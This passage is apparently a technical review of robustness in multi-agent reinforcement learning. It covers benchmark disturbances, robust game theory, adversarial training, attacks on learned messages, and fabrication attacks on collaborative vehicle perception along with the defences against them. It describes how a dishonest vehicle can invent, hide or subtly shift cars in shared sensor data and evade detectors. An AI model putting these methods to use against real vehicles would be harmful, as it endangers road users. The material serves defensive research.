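Li and colleagues, whose definitions of robustness and resilience appear in the opening section, tested cooperative teams on 18 tasks in four simulated environments:

- Two robot hands push, stack, turn or throw objects (six tasks).
- Quadrotors hold a formation, avoid obstacles or swap places (six tasks).
- Traffic signals manage a grid of 25 junctions, or a line of vehicles adjusts its speed to a leader (three tasks).
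- Solar-panel inverters keep the voltage in a power network within safe limits, with 6, 22 or 38 agents (three tasks).

They used three learning algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. All three train an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates future reward. MAPPO and HAPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier. MADDPG's actor picks one definite action, and the algorithm adds random noise to it throughout training so the agent explores.

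Li and colleagues trained every team without disturbances, then measured its score 27 times: once undisturbed, once during each of 13 disturbances, and once after each. With five random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 versions of the training program, they trained $5 \times 18 \times 34 = 3{,}060$ teams and ran $3{,}060 \times 27 = 82{,}620$ evaluation experiments.

Twelve of the disturbances alter observations or actions, in three ways:

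| Target | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | the change that most alters the agent's choice at that step | false observations from an adversary trained to lower the team's total reward |
| Actions | a random action | the action with the lowest estimated value, or the least likely one | actions from an adversary trained to lower the team's total reward |

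To find the greedy change to an observation $o$, the attacker follows the gradient of the policy network towards the false observation $\hat o$ that maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat o)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. This attack requires access to the network's weights.

Each of the six disturbances comes in two sizes: 0.1 if it affects all agents, and 0.2 if it affects only one. For observations, this number limits how far the observation can move. For actions, it is the share of the time that a substitute policy $\hat\pi$ acts in place of the agent's own:

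$$\pi_{\text{disturbed}} = \epsilon\,\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi.$$

The same disturbance probability affects more agents in a larger team. In a team of two, disturbing every agent with probability 0.1 affects 0.2 agents per step on average, the same as disturbing one agent with probability 0.2. Among 38 inverters, it affects 3.8 agents per step on average, and at least one of them 98% of the time. The learned adversary replaces a single agent's actions 20% of the time according to the paper's main text, but all the time according to its appendix.

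The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment. Li and colleagues drew 50 variants from preset ranges and reported the worst result. Solar output, for example, could be up to 30% above or below normal. Some of the ranges changed the reward, such as the penalty for collisions, so a lower score in these tests doesn't always mean worse flying. None of the 13 disturbances corrupts messages between agents.

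### What an undisturbed score predicts

Teams that scored well without disturbances also tended to score well under mild ones, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. Designers who expect severe disturbances therefore have to train and test for them separately, rather than simply training for the highest undisturbed score.

No algorithm was more robust overall, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to actions during training, which makes slips familiar. They attribute the other two algorithms' advantage to a centralised critic, which sees the whole team's information during training. This can't be the full explanation, because MADDPG also uses a centralised critic, according to Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for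 State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*

Robustness to one disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that copes with slips may fail when its sensors are wrong, and one that copes with small errors in every agent may fail when a single agent makes large errors. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but their test shows only that correlations are lower between categories than within them. The test also seems to have used 156 pairs of disturbances, although 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. If each pair was counted twice, the evidence is weaker than reported, especially for the comparison between one agent and all agents, which was barely significant.

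Another study suggests why it might matter how many agents are disturbed, and which ones. In *SIGMA*, Mingqian Li (2027) added independent noise to the observations of teams in the strategy game StarCraft II and measured how much each agent's decisions changed. The changes were more strongly correlated among agents that worked closely together, and some agents were much more sensitive than others. Independent sensor errors therefore don't necessarily average out across a team.

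### Gains from training settings alone

Li and colleagues changed one training setting at a time and measured the effect as a share of what default training had achieved:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

If an untrained team scores 20, the default team 120 and the new one 170, the gain is 50%. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

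Three changes generally helped. The first was to let the critic learn faster than the actor, so that the actor relies on more up-to-date estimates. The second was to replace ReLU, which blocks negative inputs, with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for them. The third was to keep the best version of a team from any point in training instead of the last one, because robustness and resilience kept changing after the undisturbed score had levelled off.

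Three common practices tended to hurt:

- Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, lowered scores in these tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that it amplifies errors when rewards are sparse and erratic.
- PopArt, which continually rescales the critic's targets, lowered scores too. It may be unnecessary when the scale of rewards is stable.
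- Parameter sharing, which gives all agents the same network, made it harder for them to specialise. It helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs.

These results depend on the task. On a simulated running robot in which separate agents control the joints, switching off GAE cut the reward from 19,273 to 6,629. Switching off GAE and using Leaky ReLU may also not help in combination with other settings, since both had slightly negative estimated effects when Li and colleagues analysed the best combinations.

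With the best settings for each task, the undisturbed score rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Part of this gain comes from selection, because Li and colleagues chose the settings, and the version of each team to keep, using the same kinds of scores that they then reported. A test with new disturbances might show smaller gains. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same settings, chosen without ERNIE, an existing method for robust training, also raised the three scores of teams trained with it, by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%.

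### The worst case over environments

Better settings improve a team's average score under disturbance but don't guarantee its worst-case score. Robust training aims for the policy with the highest worst-case score, $\max_\pi J^{\text{worst}}(\pi)$. The corresponding game-theoretic model is the robust Markov game. In this game, several players act over a series of states, and each judges a policy by its score in the worst environment in that player's uncertainty set. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case score by changing only its own policy.

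In the version that Wang studies, the worst case is a separate choice for every state, step and combination of actions. If $p$ gives the usual probabilities of the next states and $v$ their values, the worst-case value of what follows is

$$\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\eta}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,v(s'),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The minimum shifts up to $\eta$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. Because each choice is separate, a learner can work backwards from the last step. The price is extra pessimism. A robot that is heavier than expected stays heavy, but this model allows a different error at every step.

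Wang reports that robust equilibria exist under standard conditions. The conditions matter because *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that an uncertainty set may have no robust equilibrium even if the true game has an ordinary one. Computing a robust Nash equilibrium can be hard even for two players with opposite interests, so Wang aims for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium.

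Learning one requires computing the worst case for each combination of the other players' actions before averaging over them. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to take two actions, one leading with certainty to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and $\eta = 1/2$. The worst-case values are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If a learner averages the probabilities first, it gets an even chance of each state, and the worst case is 0. A learner could avoid this mistake by estimating the effect of every combination of actions separately, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Wang's algorithm instead draws a batch of samples for each combination that the players choose while learning.

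An earlier method by Shi and colleagues and Wang's method need at most about

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples respectively, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$, $A_*$ the largest of these, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\eta$ when all players have the same $\eta$.

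For ten robots with five actions each, 1,000 states, ten steps, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the earlier bound is about 98 trillion samples and Wang's is 5 trillion. With 100 steps, the earlier bound is lower, because Wang's grows faster with the length of the task. Both are upper limits, and learning may need far fewer samples in practice. But 1,000 states is a small number for a quadrotor, whose position and speed vary continuously.

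*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) gives guarantees for very large state spaces if the game has a suitable linear structure. Like Wang's method, it assumes a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A learner that must gather data by acting faces a harder problem, because the worst case may involve states it never visits. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) points out that one early method for this setting required the uncertainty to be very small.

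### When an adversary chooses the observations

In a robust Markov game, the players see the true state. Han and colleagues study a state-adversarial game, in which each agent has an adversary that knows the true state and shows the agent a false one. The false state must come from a permitted set, such as all positions within a certain distance of the true one. The environment still responds to the true state.

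If the adversary's policy were fixed, this would be a Dec-POMDP with unusual sensor errors, but the adversary adapts to the agents' policies.

Han and colleagues proved that a state-adversarial game may have neither a policy that is best from every state nor a robust Nash equilibrium that holds from every state. For example, there may be no best policy for a robot at a junction with one exit, on the left or the right, if it earns 1 for choosing the correct side and an adversary can always make either side look like the exit. Always going left is the best policy when the exit is on the left and the worst when it is on the right, so no policy is best in both cases.

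They therefore weight the starting states by how often they occur and look for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\Big[\min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s)\Big],$$

where $\chi$ is the adversaries' joint policy. They proved that a policy achieving this maximum exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the exit is on the left 70% of the time, the robot should always go left, for an average of 0.7.

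*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports that He and colleagues proved a Nash equilibrium can also exist under extra conditions. According to Han and colleagues, the condition is that the adversary gives each true state a different false one, so the observation still identifies the true state. This excludes the junction example.

An agent with a memory can sometimes detect a false observation. If one state always leads to a particular next state, an agent that recognised the first knows when it has reached the second, whatever the adversary shows it. The adversary's best response may be to start misleading the agent earlier. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) studied this for a single agent in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. They proved that even with unlimited memory, there may be no policy that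 is best from every starting state. For a known distribution of starting states, an equilibrium exists, and they gave the first algorithm that approximates it. The algorithm splits each step in two, with the adversary choosing the observation before the agent acts, and applies an existing solver for games in which only one player sees the state. They tested it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead. In a team, each agent would also remember different false observations.

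### Training with noise and with adversaries

The simplest way to prepare agents for faulty sensors is to train them with random noise. Han and colleagues compared this with training against a learned adversary. In their method, RMA3C, each agent has its own adversary, which learns to feed it false observations that lower the team's reward, while the agents learn policies that raise it.

In one task, a team has to spread out over a set of landmarks. The team's reward is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

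| Method | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | not reported | −390 | −401 |

The learned adversary did more damage than random noise of the same kind, and RMA3C lost much less performance than the other methods. Across four tasks, its largest advantage under the learned adversary was 54% over the weakest competitor in one task, compared with 29% over the strongest competitor in that task. The test favoured RMA3C because the adversaries came from its own training. A new adversary trained against the finished team might expose weaknesses that these adversaries did not.

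For the grid robots, Ahmed instead computed the attacks against a frozen copy of an earlier policy. An attacker that adapted to the robots during training had made their policy almost deterministic within a few updates, which ended exploration. Once the robots had learned the basic task, the training objective also penalised the policy if its action probabilities changed a lot between a correct observation and the most damaging nearby one. Ahmed chose which version to keep by its success under attack on separate validation maps.

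With these changes, 59.2% of robots reached their goals in the worst of 21 attack settings, up from 2.5%. Without an attack, the success rate was 96.7%, slightly higher than before.

### Smoothing a policy and certifying its actions

A policy can also become more stable if it averages over noisy versions of its input. To smooth a policy, one adds random noise to an observation many times, records which action the policy chooses each time, and takes the most frequent action. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the top action in place with probability $p_A$, the smoothed policy provably keeps choosing it for any change to the observation of length up to

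$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.32.

The guarantee is limited. Each of Ahmed's robots sees a window of 5 by 5 cells with three values per cell, or 75 values in all. The strongest attacks could change every value by 0.2, a change of length $0.2 \times \sqrt{75} = 1.73$, which is far outside the radius in this example. The certificate also covers only one action at one moment, and it doesn't show that the action is right or that the team will succeed.

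Ahmed used smoothing only as a training aid, adding a term that rewarded policies whose top action stayed on top by a wide margin under random noise. This raised success in the worst attack setting to 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three training runs, and left success without an attack at 95.0%. The average gain over all 21 settings was much smaller, at 2.4 points. After training, the robots acted on single, unsmoothed observations, so the certificate did not apply to the policy they used. Ahmed acknowledges this and treats the certified radius only as a check. When Ahmed instead applied the same term while training a copy of the finished policy, success without an attack collapsed.

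### Attacks on coordination itself

The attacks described so far are designed to change an agent's action or lower the team's reward. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead attack the links between agents. They measure these links by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

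At the start of each training episode, their method randomly splits the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$. The influence of the second group on the first has two parts:

$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \,\big|\, a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t\big) + I\big(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \,\big|\, \tau_t\big).$$

The first part is how much the second group's actions $a^{G_2}$ affect what the first group sees next. The attacker reduces it by blanking out the observations that carry the most information about the second group. The second part is how closely the two groups' actions depend on each other, given the history $\tau$. The attacker reduces this by sometimes replacing the first group's actions with ones that have little to do with the second group's.

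In StarCraft II battles, teams trained this way won more often than teams trained with random noise, gradient attacks or learned adversaries. Some of the other teams resisted the attack they had trained against but did badly when Lee and colleagues disrupted their coordination. The new training also helped when a unit was missing, which had not happened in training. In one eight-unit battle with a missing unit, the team won 88.4% of the time. A team trained with random noise in its observations, instead of having them blanked out, won 78.1% of the time, and one trained with a gradient attack won 38.5%. Units trained with the new method had learned to cover for one another, for example by having a healthier unit take the place of a badly damaged one at the front.

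Training against stronger attacks did not always make the team stronger. The method limits the size of the smaller group and makes the attacks on actions more frequent only once the team wins often enough. In a battle with five units, training worked best when the smaller group had at most one member. With larger groups, the attacks were too severe for the team to learn a good response.

### When caution prevents cooperation

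Overly strong attacks during training can also teach agents not to rely on one another. In the stag hunt described earlier, hare always earns 2, while stag earns 5 if the partner joins and −5 if it doesn't. An agent that prepares for a fully hostile partner expects −5 from hunting stag, so it always hunts hare. If the partner fails to join only 10% of the time, hunting stag earns 4 on average, twice what the cautious agent earns. With a smaller uncertainty set, limited to partners that fail at most 10% of the time, the agent's worst case for stag is also 4, so it cooperates.

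Choosing that set is difficult in a team, because any combination of members could fail. With ten robots, there are 1,023 combinations with at least one failure. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common shortcuts. Some methods treat all teammates as adversaries, which can make agents so pessimistic that they stop cooperating. Others train on many combinations but spend too little time on each.

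Their own method, MIR3, uses no adversary during training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward $r_t$ at each step:

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $I(h_t; a_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An agent then reacts to what it has seen only if doing so earns enough reward. If a teammate behaves strangely, the agent is less likely to be thrown off course. The penalty has to be moderate, since an agent that ignored its history altogether could not respond to anything.

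Li, Xu and colleagues proved that this objective is a lower bound on a combination of ordinary and worst-case performance. The proof assumes that the possible histories are evenly covered, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. The assumption did not hold in their experiments, but MIR3 was still more robust than the alternatives in StarCraft II and in simulations of quadrotors and robot swarms.

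### From simulators to real teams

All scores in the large study by Li and colleagues come from simulation, although they describe the environments as real-world. The simulated hands and quadrotors follow the physics of existing robots, and they expect the trained policies to transfer to hardware. The voltage tasks use public data on power networks. The traffic environment includes a network of 28 junctions from Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because its signals differ in their observations and available actions. The remaining traffic tasks use an artificial grid and a line of simulated vehicles.

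The disturbances may also be unrealistic even where the physics is realistic, because Li and colleagues chose the noise, attacks and ranges themselves instead of taking them from records of failures. A damaged sensor may give the same wrong reading for an hour, and fog may affect every quadrotor at once. But few accidental faults are as precisely targeted as an attack that uses the policy's own gradients. A team could therefore do better in practice than under the study's attacks and still fail under an ordinary fault that the study didn't include.

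Li, Xu and colleagues also ran MIR3 on physical robots that had to gather in one place. It earned 14.29% more reward than the best competing method. This shows that the advantage can hold outside the simulator, but the evidence covers only one simple task. Operators could learn more about their own teams by recording sensor and motor faults in service and replaying them in the simulator before deploying each new policy.

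## Connected vehicles and learned messages that may be false

Agents can be misled by other agents' reports as well as by their own faulty sensors, and one sender's error or lie can spread to many recipients. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles send each other sensor data by radio, and each merges what it receives with its own view. A car passing a parked lorry can then detect a cyclist hidden behind the lorry using data from a car on the other side.

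### What cars share

Most of these systems use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, distinguish three kinds of system by what the vehicles send:

- Raw data. Each car sends its whole point cloud. The recipient can simply overlay the clouds, but sending them takes a lot of bandwidth.
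- Learned features. Each car runs the first layers of a neural network on its own data and sends the result, a grid of numbers that summarises each patch of road. The recipient fuses the grids, and the remaining layers find the objects. Most current research uses this method.
- Detected objects. Each car sends only the positions and sizes of the boxes it has drawn around objects. This takes little bandwidth but loses detail.

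Sharing learned features can greatly improve how well a car detects objects. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a busy junction in which a car's average precision was 63.5 on its own and 81.3 with features from five partners. Average precision is a score out of 100 that falls when a car misses objects or detects ones that aren't there.

Merging works only if the data describe the same moment and use the same coordinates. A LiDAR scan takes about 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If a partner's data are one scan old, the merged picture may show that car more than a metre behind its true position, or show it twice. If a sender's estimate of its own position is wrong, everything it reports shifts by the same amount. An error in its heading shifts distant objects more than near ones, and an error of two degrees displaces an object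 50 metres away by 1.7 metres.

A dishonest participant can choose the errors in its messages. Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this, because they protect a message after the sender has written it. An attacker who controls a car with a valid identity can falsify the data before signing it.

### Inventing and hiding cars

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a nonexistent car appear or a real one disappear. They ran 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, each with three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker.

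The attacker falsifies raw data by calculating where its laser beams would have hit the imaginary car and changing its points to match. To falsify learned features, it uses the detection network's gradient to alter a 5-by-5-metre square of the feature grid. It cannot wait for the other cars' current data, so it prepares each attack using the previous scan and adapts it to the next scan.

| What cars share | Fake car appears | Real car disappears |
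|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Learned features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When cars share detected objects, an attacker can easily add a false box but cannot delete one that an honest car reports. The test for fake cars was lenient because it counted a fake car as successful if any detected box overlapped the intended location at all.

As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each car also share a map that marks the ground as free, occupied or unknown. A car detected on ground that another vehicle sees as free is suspicious, and so is a moving, occupied patch of road where no car was detected. They report that this method caught 91.5% of attacks with false alarms below 3%, although the results for individual attacks in the table range from 81% to 84%.

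The method depends on an honest vehicle seeing the place in question. In the simulations, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. A second attacker lowered the detection rate by 5 points on average. Delay was a bigger problem. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues delayed half of all scans by 100 milliseconds and kept false alarms below 5%, the method found 60% of false objects and 40% of missing ones. Without its step for aligning the scans in time, it found only 35% and 15%. Position errors of up to 20 centimetres lowered the detection rate by about 3 points. The same delays and position errors hardly affected the attacks.

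The study also used three real cars, which recorded eight scenarios at Mcity, a closed test site. Zhang, Jin and colleagues applied the attacks to the recordings and passed the results to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, so no real car drove on the falsified data. In one scenario, a fake car crossing the victim's path appeared in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped the victim during its turn. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision.

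### Checking partners against one's own view

A car can also check its partners without a shared map, by comparing their data with what it sees itself. Li, Fang and colleagues' method, ROBOSAC, works as follows:

1. The car detects objects using only its own data.
2. It picks a few partners at random and detects objects again with their data included.
3. If the two results are similar enough, it uses the second. Otherwise it assumes that the group contains a liar and picks another.
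4. If it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own view.

Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of partners lie and the car picks $s$ of them at a time. The probability that at least one of $N$ groups is free of liars is

$$p = 1 - \left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]^N.$$

If 20% of partners are liars, seven attempts at picking a group of three have a 99% chance of finding at least one group without a liar. The formula treats each partner as honest or dishonest independently of the others. If exactly one of five partners is a liar, only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three exclude it, and seven attempts succeed 97% of the time. Each attempt took about 27 milliseconds on a graphics card, and new data arrived every 200 milliseconds, so there was time for about seven attempts.

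| Simulated situation | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Own view only | 63.5 |
| Five honest partners | 81.3 |
| One liar among five partners, no defence | 39.7 |
| One liar among five partners, up to seven attempts | 77.3 |

Without a defence, a single vehicle sending false messages made sharing much worse than driving alone. In a separate test, adversarial training, the usual alternative to ROBOSAC, scored 75.6 against the attack used in training and 43.2 against another. Li, Fang and colleagues scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks with ROBOSAC.

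ROBOSAC can be used only if the share of agents sending false messages is known or estimated. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, removed this requirement with a search that needed at most 8 checks in their tests, compared with up to 46 for ROBOSAC. On DAIR-V2X, a set of recordings from real roads, an attack lowered average precision from 59.4 to 36.6. Their method raised it to 58.3, adversarial training to 50.2 and ROBOSAC to 42.2.

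Hu and colleagues set the threshold for suspicious disagreement midway between recent scores of accepted groups and recent scores of rejected ones, instead of fixing it in advance. They state a guarantee on how often this threshold errs, but the proof confuses the high end of the honest groups' scores with the low end, so the guarantee doesn't follow and the support for the method is experimental.

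Both methods look for attackers whose data change the result a lot. The attacks in these tests did change it a lot, because they were designed to cause as many detection errors as possible. Li, Fang and colleagues warned in 2023 that a subtler attack might go unnoticed, though they knew of none.

### Half a metre at a time

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes such an attack. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre per frame, without inventing or hiding any cars. The victim's tracking software treats a series of these shifts as sideways movement. Its prediction software then extends that movement over the next two seconds, so a car that is staying in its lane appears to be cutting in.

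The defences described so far are badly suited to this attack. If a car 4 metres long appears half a metre to one side, its true and false outlines differ over a strip of 2 square metres. The method that compares maps of free and occupied ground raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds about 2.7 square metres. Other defences compare whole feature grids, but the attack changes only about 50 of 140,000 locations. In tests with shifts of up to half a metre, the older defences caught at most about 13% of attacks. ROBOSAC caught no more than 5% even with shifts as large as 2 metres.

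Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence compares features only around objects close enough to affect the car's driving. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data and 49% to 53% in recordings from real roads. It works because the attacker usually has to amplify its features to outweigh those of honest cars, and the amplification becomes detectable when the comparison is limited to one object.

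An attacker could usually avoid detection by leaving out the amplification, though the attack would succeed less often. In single-frame tests on the road recordings, the full attack moved the car as intended in 76% of cases, and the defence caught 80.5% of attacks. A simpler version without amplification succeeded in 58% of cases, and the defence caught only 9%.

The victim was in danger much more often in the simulated data than in the road recordings. Zhang, Zhang and Mao counted a case as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated cases, depending on the fusion method and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7% to 11% of cases from real roads.

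The victim also drove in a simulator, because recorded traffic cannot react to it. A false cut-in made it brake in 9 of 12 runs on clear roads. In 4 of 10 other runs, the attack made a stopped car partly blocking the lane seem out of the way, and the victim braked late. These results show that small errors can build up into a dangerous manoeuvre, but no equivalent test has used a moving car on a real road.

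### Messages in a learned code

The cars' messages describe the road, so a recipient can compare them with its own observations. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents can learn their own way of communicating. Each agent's network produces a message along with its action, and the other agents' networks take that message as an input. No designer decides what the messages mean, and training reinforces whichever ones help the team earn rewards. People usually can't read these messages, unlike the plain-language reports that language-model agents exchange.

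*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes three kinds of chance error in learned messages. A message can get lost, pick up noise, or merge with others so that the recipient gets only their sum. One remedy for lost messages is to send a new one only when it differs enough from the last or a set time has passed. Recipients keep using the last message until then, so the agents depend on fewer transmissions. Another remedy is to include the noisy channel in training, so that agents learn a code that still works when parts of a message are wrong.

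Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied deliberate errors. Their attacker knows the agents' networks and alters some of the messages reaching one agent at a time, choosing those to which that agent's decision is most sensitive. In almost every case, this worked at least as well as picking messages at random.

Timing mattered too, but no single rule for choosing the moment was best everywhere. The full method, which chose the victim, message and moment, did the most damage in half of the 30 combinations of task, message type and attack frequency. Standen and colleagues report that in those cases it did 42% better on average than the alternatives. More attacks didn't always do more damage. In a simulation with four road junctions, one version of the method caused 18 collisions per episode when it attacked half of the time steps, and 14 when it attacked three quarters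 of them.

The type of message made a bigger difference. The agents in that simulation either shared their full observations or used a learned code with only four possible messages. Without an attack, both teams had about 0.15 collisions per episode. Under the worst attacks, the team that shared observations had 22, and the team with the learned code had 0.67. A small code gives an attacker fewer false messages to choose from, and agents that receive little information may also rely on it less. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and they cover only one learned code.

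Some attacks improved performance. In a navigation task, altered messages raised the score of the team with the learned code from 0.68 to as much as 1.38. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents had not learned the best policy, so a disturbance could move them away from poor behavior. When an attack causes no harm in testing, the reason may therefore be poor training as much as robustness.

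### Voting over subsets of messages

These experiments measure how agents cope with particular attacks. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain, as long as there are few enough of them.

Consider a team of ten, in which each agent receives nine messages per step. During training, when all messages are honest, the agent sees its own observations and only two of the nine messages, chosen at random. It therefore learns to act on any pair. In use, it works out an action for every possible pair, of which there are

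$$\binom{9}{2} = 36.$$

It then combines the 36 proposals into one action. If actions are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median. If they are separate options, such as left and right, it takes the one with the most votes.

Suppose two of the nine messages are false. The other seven form $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ pairs, so 21 of the 36 proposals are clean and at most 15 are corrupted. The median cannot be higher than every clean proposal, or lower than every clean proposal, because at least half of the proposals, or 18, would have to be corrupted. If the clean proposals are between 40 and 50 km/h, the agent drives at a speed in that range, even if every corrupted proposal is 200 km/h.

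With three false messages, only $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs are clean and 21 are corrupted. The corrupted proposals can determine the median, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The table shows how many clean subsets remain for different subset sizes. Bold marks a clean majority.

| Messages per subset | All subsets | Clean with 1 liar | 2 liars | 3 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | **8** | **7** | **6** | **5** |
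| 2 | 36 | **28** | **21** | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 84 | **56** | 35 | 20 | 10 |

With smaller subsets of messages, the agent can tolerate more liars but has less information for each proposal. An agent that acts on one message at a time can tolerate four liars out of nine, but it cannot combine two partial reports.

Corrupted pairs can win a vote between separate options even when most pairs are clean. With two liars, the 21 clean pairs might split evenly between three actions, giving each 7 votes, while the 15 corrupted pairs all vote for a fourth. The winner needs more than 15 votes to guarantee that at least one clean pair supports it. The agent can check this at every step if it knows the maximum number of liars, even if it doesn't know who they are.

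If every vote meets this condition, the agent's total reward is at least the lowest it could get by acting on honest pairs. The guarantee for numerical actions is weaker, because the median may be a compromise that no honest pair proposed. If some pairs would steer left around an obstacle and others right, the median could be straight ahead. The guarantee also ensures only that liars cannot push the agent outside the range of honest proposals, which may themselves be poor.

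Large teams have too many subsets for the agent to try them all, so it can use a random sample instead. The guarantee then holds with a probability that rises with the sample size.

Sun and colleagues tested subsets of two in a food-collecting game with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. They also trained attackers to find the most harmful false messages. With one or two attackers, the agents earned about as much as without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the agents still did better than undefended agents and agents with adversarial training, both of which sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

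### Learning which messages to trust

Voting gives every sender equal weight, even one whose message contradicts what the agent has just seen. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead let the agent judge each message. For example, the agent can give less weight to a message that the target is somewhere it has already searched.

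The agent first scores each action using its own observations and memory. Each message $m$ then adds its own scores, multiplied by a weight $w_m$ between 0 and 1:

$$v(a) = v_{\text{own}}(a) + \sum_m w_m\,v_m(a), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}.$$

Suppose the agent's own scores are 0.5 for left and 0 for right, and a false message adds 3 to right. At full weight, the message reduces the probability of going left to 8%. At a weight of 0.1, the agent still goes left 55% of the time.

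A second network sets the weights. To train it, Yu and colleagues falsified two thirds of the messages in a set of examples, half of these messages at random and half using gradients. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action that the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. A falsified message can therefore be labelled reliable if it still favours that action.

In three tasks with five agents each, this method did best overall against four kinds of attack that had not been used in training. Subset voting gave some protection but did poorly when nobody lied. Yu and colleagues attribute this to cases where only one sender has a piece of information. With nine messages and subsets of two, each message appears in only 8 of the 36 pairs. If only one sender knows where the target is, the other 28 pairs vote without that knowledge, and the agent is likely to ignore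 it. Subset voting protects an agent by outvoting a single false message, so it can also outvote a single true one, such as a warning from the only car that can see a cyclist behind a lorry.

Learned weights don't fully solve this problem. They worked least well in a treasure hunt where each agent knew only its own treasure's position and needed others to collect it. The recipients had little to check the messages against, and the network's precision in judging them was 76%, compared with 86% in a food-collecting task.

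The comparison also put voting at a disadvantage. Each message was false with a probability of up to 30%. At 30%, an agent with four incoming messages would receive two or more false ones 35% of the time, which is too many for voting's guarantee to hold at any subset size. Learned weights have no such limit on false messages, but they also have no guarantee, because the network could rate a false message as reliable.

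### Enough honest senders, and separate errors

Subset voting needs honest senders to outnumber liars by a margin that grows with the size of the subsets. Learned weights can in principle work with fewer honest senders, because the agent also uses its own observations. But if most messages are false, little useful information is left, no matter how well the agent identifies the false ones.

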